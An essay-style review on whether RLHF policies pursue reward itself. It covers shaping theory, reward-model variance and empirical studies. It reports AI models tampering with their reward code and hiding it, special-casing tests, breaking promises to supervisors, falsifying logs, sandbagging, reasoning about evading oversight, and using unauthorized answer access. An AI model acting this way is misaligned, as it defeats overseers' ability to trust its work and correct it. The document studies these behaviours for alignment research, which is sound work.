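Turner's essay analyzed model-free algorithms, so it covers language models trained with PPO. That doesn't settle how these models behave, because a model-free algorithm can still produce a policy that plans. If such a policy also has a concept of reward, it could plan to obtain reward. Conversely, a planning algorithm may pursue a learned estimate that has little to do with reward. A reply in *Why do you think that a model-based approach will outperform a model-free approach?* argues that Turner's lesson extends beyond model-free algorithms. It does as a point about definitions, but using it to predict behavior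 requires separate evidence for each kind of system.

### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Some commenters object to the essay's title because they distinguish the target of the training algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. PPO adjusts parameters to raise average reward, so reward is the algorithm's target in a straightforward sense, but it may or may not be the policy's target. Similarly, a biologist can correctly say that evolution favors fitness while agreeing that most animals have no concept of it.

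Turner's argument depends only on this distinction and is mostly consistent with the ordinary mathematics of reinforcement learning. In his original essay he went further, concluding that reward "does not express relative goodness and is therefore not an optimization target at all". He later softened this to the claim that reward doesn't automatically describe the trained AI's values.

The softer version fits RLHF better. Developers fit r̂ to give better answers higher scores, and during policy training the same scores scale the updates. In slides on reward in human agency, de Font Reaulx (2026) describes a similar tension between two demands on reward, to provide update signals and to be an optimization target. r̂ can predict people's preferences well or badly regardless of its effect on the policy, so the gap r* − r̂ means the same thing whether or not Turner is right.

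### Specification gaming and reward optimization

By 2025, language models often exploited flaws in their tasks, for example by writing code that returned the expected test results without solving the problem. People asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He replied in a later essay that "reward hacking" has covered two kinds of behavior since a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. In specification gaming, a system finds unintended outputs that score well. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function or searching for the text that its reward model scores highest. Turner says nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, which he had never denied.

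Turner acknowledges that motives are hard to establish from behavior. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also see reward as useful for some other goal, or value reward itself. To support his prediction, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model rarely tampered with its reward function, but he notes that researchers don't yet know how to test for reward optimization that doesn't involve tampering.

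Turner also withdrew one of his earlier arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to develop early to become a system's main goal, but that early in training a system wouldn't yet have a concept of reward. People, for example, come to value friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. That text also undermines the comparison with blue walls, because it contains many examples of agents that maximize reward and hardly any of agents that act to make walls blue.

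For this reason among others, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. A model might also imitate descriptions of advanced AI in its training data, and developers could probably produce a reward optimizer just by instructing a model to maximize reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. He would count the prediction as false if a credible published result showed a system that, without training or instructions aimed at this, chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

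The boundary between the two behaviors isn't always clear. One reply to the later essay describes an AI system that was told to minimize a program's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero. Another commenter classifies the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming, but accepts that there are borderline cases. In RLHF, an answer that persuades a rater or a reward model to overrate it is also a borderline case. It could count as an unintended way of doing the task or as deceiving the process that assigns reward, which Turner lists among the ways of influencing the signal.

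His 2022 definition of a reward optimizer makes this harder, because it explicitly doesn't require the agent to represent reward. A policy that has learned to give overrated answers reliably gets reward without doing the task, so it might meet the definition out of habit alone. To distinguish habit from pursuit of reward, developers could change the scoring rule and tell the model about the change before training it further. A policy that pursues reward would adapt its answers at once, while a policy with fixed habits would keep giving the old ones until further training changed them. Even then, a model might adapt because it treats the new rule as an instruction.

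Some commenters doubt that the distinction matters much in practice. One points out that a finished model may have no reward signal to overwrite, and suggests that "weak" reward optimization, a tendency to do whatever would score well, is nearly as dangerous. The reply is that the distinction affects what developers should work on. If developers were confident that models would pursue reward itself, they would have more reason to protect the reward process and less reason to worry that a model had acquired some unrelated goal.

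Turner concludes that people must explain why models try to look good "not by definition, but by training". This rejects the claim that reward is by definition the policy's goal, which is separate from the claim that every learned reward r̂ must differ from the true reward r*. Someone can consistently accept either claim and reject the other.

### Overoptimization without a motive

The policy that maximizes learned reward minus the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β). This formula includes the learned reward but doesn't describe how the policy works internally. In the earlier example, where the reward model scored a bad answer C too high, C rose from 1% to 98% of answers as the penalty weakened. That policy is just a list of three probabilities, so it can't represent reward or want anything, but its true reward still fell almost to zero.

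Each policy gradient step makes an answer more likely when its score is above the baseline, so an overrated answer becomes more common whether it came from a plan to get reward or from a random variation in wording. Turner's later essay is consistent with this. In its terms, overoptimization is usually specification gaming that training has strengthened.

Turner's argument weakens one part of the case for the construction view. If some terrible answer has the highest learned reward but the policy never gives it or anything like it, training won't reinforce it. Turner therefore advises people to stop worrying about finding objectives that are "safe to maximize". For RLHF, this suggests that developers need r̂ to be right about the answers the policy gives during training, and that errors on other answers are less urgent.

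Those distant errors would matter more if the policy did pursue reward. Suppose a model has learned from text that reward models overrate a certain kind of false citation. If it pursues a high score, it could use such a citation in its first answer to a new kind of question, even if it had never been reinforced for doing so there. Overoptimization doesn't require reward-seeking, but reward-seeking can let a policy exploit errors in the reward model that trial and error would have missed.

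The shaping argument doesn't apply to best-of-n, which doesn't train the policy. Its selection step does maximize the learned reward. Suppose the starting policy in the same example, which gives A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%, generates 10 answers. The overrated answer C is among them about 10% of the time, and average true reward rises from 1.49 to 1.81. With 100 answers, C is among them 63% of the time, and average true reward falls to 0.73. Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall with both best-of-n and PPO, so overoptimization occurs both when reward shapes the policy and when it only selects among the policy's answers.

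### Rewards that differ from the goal on purpose

If reward is a teaching signal, a good reward need not equal the true reward at every step. Designers of reinforcement learning systems have long used extra rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. Turner cites this as the most prominent exception to the habit of treating reward as a statement of what is ultimately good.

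Careless shaping can ruin a policy. Suppose that a robot earns 1 for putting an item in the bin, and its designer adds 0.5 for picking the item up. The robot can then earn more by picking it up and dropping it again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′

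F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose holding the item has a potential of 0.5, all other states have a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Picking the item up now gives a reward of 0.45. Dropping it one step later gives a reward of −0.5, which is −0.45 after discounting, so the cycle yields no net reward.

The general proof adds up the extra rewards along a whole sequence of states. The term γ · Φ(s′) from each move cancels the discounted −Φ(s) from the next, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), shaping lowers every policy's average total reward by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same.

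The potential doesn't have to be correct for this to work. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that any potential preserves the ranking, though in tasks that end, every final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the sum includes an extra term that depends on where the agent finishes. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other addition to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can lead to a worse policy in some environments. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), bonuses that an agent can collect at every step are a particular problem because they can favor prolonging the task.

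The same arithmetic applies to a language model if each token, or piece of a word, counts as a step and the state is the text so far. With no discounting, a potential on unfinished answers changes the total score of every answer to a prompt by the same constant, which cancels in the formula for the optimal policy. The potential of the text so far is also subtracted from the remaining reward at each point, so it acts like a baseline in the policy gradient. If finished answers had a potential that grew with length, the model would be rewarded for longer answers.

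Wiewiora (2003) proved a related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. Shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates. An agent trained with shaping and an agent that starts with the adjusted estimates make identical updates if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between the estimates. A well-chosen potential can therefore speed up learning and a poor one can make it very slow, but neither changes which policy is best.

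A shaped reward can differ from the true one at every step and still lead to the right policy. This offers only limited support for Turner's claim that reward functions don't represent goals, because the guarantee is about the total reward of whole policies. Designers who rely on that guarantee still treat the total as a statement of what they want.

Shaping also cannot repair a bad reward model. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that adds a learned shaping function to a reward model's scores, and cites the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That policy is optimal for the learned reward r̂, so if r̂ overrates a bad answer, shaping of this form preserves the error.

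### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast a policy improves under different reward models. Besides accuracy, it considers reward variance, which measures how widely scores are spread across the answers the current policy tends to give. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give all the likely ones almost the same score, which makes the policy gradient close to zero.

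"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the training time needed to raise either the learned or the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the starting policy. Other things being equal, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The paper also proves that, for policies that can adjust each answer's probability separately, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model works faster because it scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

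In an invented example of the trade-off, the starting policy and the true rewards of answers A, B and C (2, 1 and 0) are the same as before. One reward model scores the answers 1, 0.99 and −1, which is the right order. The other scores them 0.9, −1 and 1, which wrongly puts C first.

| KL penalty β | Average true reward, correct ranking | Average true reward, wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1.49 | 1.49 |
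| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 1.74 | about 0 |

The flawed reward model is better under moderate optimization because it clearly separates the two common answers. Under strong optimization, its error about the rare answer outweighs this advantage.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and a gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the starting policy's own answers and comparisons from an existing dataset. They built a sixth by shrinking the differences between the gold scores while keeping the answers in the same order. The table shows three of the trained models, the constructed one and the gold model, with all scores put on the same scale.

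| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

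The constructed reward model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward also raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself, where the gap between the training reward and the true reward was exactly zero. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

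After one pass, the rise in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and a negative correlation with accuracy alone. These figures cover only six reward models, one of which the team had designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation means little. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. They also stress that accuracy remains desirable, since accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

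The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. A reward model may clearly separate the likely answers of one language model but give nearly equal scores to those of another. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no single reward model gave the best result for all of them. One reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score didn't rise to match.

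## What trained models show about pursuing reward

If training taught models to pursue reward itself, a model that could edit the code computing its reward should sometimes do so. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this at Anthropic by training a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. At first it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics or flattering the user, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the last environment, which they kept out of training, the model could edit what looked like the code for its own reward.

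The model overwrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and in 7 of those it also took steps to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never overwrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Turner reports 8 of about 33,000 for the same experiment, and may have confused the total with the number of hidden cases. Both figures fit his prediction that models rarely tamper with reward, although training on milder gaming made tampering more common. The experiment provides less evidence about subtler ways of pursuing reward, such as working out what a grader checks and writing to satisfy it.

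### Correct labels and a worse policy

In later experiments, behavior got worse even though the training signal was correct. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), a project Turner mentored, used GPT-4o-mini and short programming problems, each with a set of test cases that included one wrong test. A correct program fails the wrong test, but a program with a special case for that test's input can pass it. The researchers counted such special cases as hacks.

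The model hacked 28% of the time when it was instructed to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. An AI judge and manual checks then filtered ten answers per problem to keep only honest ones, which left 146 examples. Fine-tuning on these examples with the instruction still in the prompt reduced hacking on new problems of the same type. Fine-tuning with the instruction removed made the model hack more than it had before training, even though every example ended in an honest program.

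The likely reason is that the examples also contained the model's reasoning. Half of them mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake, considered a workaround, and wrote the correct function. Write z for the reasoning and a for the program. The update follows the gradient

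∇ log π(z, a) = ∇ log π(z) + ∇ log π(a | z)

The label depends only on a, but the first term also makes the reasoning more likely. The model therefore learns to think about passing tests without being told to, and on a new problem that thinking may lead to a hack.

Training on the same 146 examples increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with, but leaving the instruction in during training reduced it more. Because the effect carried over to other models, it can't come entirely from hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up.

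The experiment was limited to supervised fine-tuning on honest examples, so training never penalized a hack. Reinforcement learning would also sample hacks and score them low, and one commenter on the post expected longer training to push hacking below its original rate. Nobody had tested whether the effect persists when the reasoning is left out. The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models hack.

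The labels were also perfect only for the programs. If developers also care about the reasoning, the true reward r* covers both, and a label based on the program alone misses part of it. But scoring the reasoning isn't an easy fix, because a model might learn to hide its intentions instead of abandoning them.

Turner takes the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A commenter points out that this goes further than the evidence. The reasoning was part of the text the model learned to produce, so training unsurprisingly made such text more common. But training could produce the same text through a different internal computation, and the experiment doesn't show which one was strengthened.

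### The same reward under a different prompt

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt in the opposite direction. Developers add an instruction asking for the behavior they don't want, train on the same reward or examples as before, and remove the instruction when they use the model. They want the model to link the bad behavior to the instruction instead of adopting it generally.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, sketch a mathematical explanation. Write T(M, C) for how strongly a model M shows some trait in a context C. Suppose that training continues until the trait reaches the level T* that the reward favors, whatever the prompt. Starting from a model M₀, training has to raise the trait by

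T* − T(M₀, C)

In an invented example, reward is highest when the model's flattery level is 0.9. With an ordinary training prompt, the model starts at 0.2, so training raises flattery by 0.7. With a training prompt that asks for flattery, the model starts at 0.8, so training raises it by only 0.1. If the whole increase carries over to ordinary prompts, flattery on those prompts ends at 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

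How much carries over has to be tested. But the explanation suggests that developers can choose a prompt with little compute by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the trait before they train on it. They also need a prompt that doesn't bring out the behavior they want to teach, or the model will learn less of that too.

Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, found that inoculation worked only when the instruction's meaning matched the trait. They warn that the model may keep the trait and show it when something in a prompt triggers it. Inoculation also had side effects. In one experiment, inoculating a model against writing in Spanish changed how much it learned to write in capital letters, for reasons they couldn't explain. They used only supervised fine-tuning and did not test whether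 the results hold for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). Models that learned to hack their coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling them during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this wider misbehavior, although the reward still favored hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy as partial and cites later work in which the misbehavior returned under certain triggers.

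The gap r* − r̂ compares two scores for the same output. These results concern a different mismatch, between the behavior that the reward favored in training and what the policy does in new situations. Improving the reward model doesn't remove this mismatch, because two policies that give the same answers in training earn the same reward, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. The mismatch can also help developers, since with inoculation, a reward that favors bad behavior can produce a policy that behaves fairly well once the instruction is gone.

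### Changing what a model believes about its grader

While the grader is accurate, a model that does what its developers want can behave identically to one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. Changing the scoring rule similarly helps distinguish habit from pursuit of reward.

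Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behaved, so the models had no behavior to imitate.

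Setting the two parties against each other was essential. In earlier trials the documents covered only one party, and models assumed that the other parties agreed with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies in log-odds. Write R₁ for how often a model uses a style when it believes that the grader likes it, and R₂ for how often it does so when it believes that the grader dislikes it:

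gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

The team applied this to four stages of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over three coding styles and 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and European law, changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python problems but mixed on more realistic coding tasks.

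They then tested a choice that matters more than coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Training stage | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

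The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they could edit the tests. On short Python problems, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for one model, compared with 33 without this training, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2.

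Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They acknowledge that the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and that the invented documents may have changed more than the intended belief.

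Even so, this is the best evidence here that training can make a policy respond to what it expects a grader to reward. Fixed habits alone would not change with the model's beliefs about the grader. But the result does not meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because a model that breaks its promise gives up honesty for reward while still completing the coding task.

### Reasoning about graders during training

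Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about how they will be scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the same o3 training run. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the situation in the prompt. In one test, a model that wasn't supposed to use code reasoned about whether anyone could see it doing so.

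This metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both ability and good behavior. In the behavior tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it might be in a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, which also appeared in a task where the length stayed about the same. More metagaming didn't always mean worse behavior. In one task, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it started.

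OpenAI later gave o3 safety training, and the results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the apparent success in the first row could mean either that the model learned to act well for good reasons or that it learned to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. They were still working on a way to tell which.

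According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported similar behavior in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document describing the model's safety tests. Early versions of the model speculated about what a grader would check and wrote their answers to suit. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader during a test, which changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward, so the representation was helping the model score well.

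The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's output indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being in an evaluation much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

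Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, which tests AI systems. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

### Why the motive stays open

A model will act the same way while a grader is present whether it values reward itself or uses it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further modification. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, so their measure can't distinguish between the two.

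A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it is pursuing reward. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the two o3 versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so some of these actions came without such reasoning. When the reasoning appears, it can be hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" gradually came to refer to oversight. In other places the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. They conclude that readers can't tell directly from the reasoning why the model took a misaligned action.

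*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which models are asked for one kind of number, odd or even, and given a hint that the other kind earns reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early version or the finished model. It sometimes did so even when told explicitly that this would be misaligned, or warned that people would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it decided that the warning was a bluff.

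People disagree about the motives behind this behavior. One commenter on the experiment argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such obvious misbehavior, so the model probably just wants reward in the current task. One of the researchers replies that the model might reasonably expect no consequences, and that "we can't tell what it is". A commenter on a forum copy of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* notes that the model often talks itself into the interpretation that the developers wanted the misaligned action. Such a model may be following a distorted idea of its instructions rather than seeking reward for its own sake.

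Some apparent reward-seeking may also be habit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes habits instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. When its author tells a Claude Opus model that overstating the success of its work annoys the user, the model readily agrees and then does it again. A model trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, would have changed its approach. But the author also accepts that in some situations models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. Both can be true if a model pursues reward on tasks that resemble its training and otherwise mostly follows habits.

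### How far the results carry over to RLHF

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a reward model trained on human comparisons. Denison and colleagues designed their own environments for the model to game. Redwood Research's models learned from unit tests. The o3 results come from capabilities training and involve beliefs about an automated code grader. The perfect-labels experiment and Tan and colleagues' work on inoculation used supervised fine-tuning without a reward model.

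The mismatch between the reward given and the policy learned should carry over to RLHF. A policy gradient uses a score in the same way whether it comes from a unit test or from a model of human preferences. The update strengthens everything in the sampled answer, including parts that the score ignores, and its effect depends on the prompt. The size of the effect may be quite different in RLHF, though, and these experiments don't show how large it would be in ordinary chatbots.

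Reasoning about graders is harder to transfer from coding tasks to learned reward models. Coding tasks often give clear clues about what earns reward, such as a test file that the model can sometimes read, while a learned reward model gives none. Wang and colleagues note that tests are also flawed because they usually check only the final answer and ignore how the model reached it, whereas human-preference rewards are more likely to favor an authoritative tone or neat formatting. A policy can learn to use neat formatting by trial and error, without representing who prefers it.

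But a chatbot could also learn about raters' preferences from the text it trains on. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues that gave a model documents describing what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved in line with those preferences. They also suggest that a model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, as models trained on code seem to be in coding tasks. Their method could be used to test this. Researchers could give one copy of a chatbot documents in which raters prefer confident answers and users prefer cautious ones, give another copy the reverse, and compare how the two answer questions at several stages of RLHF.
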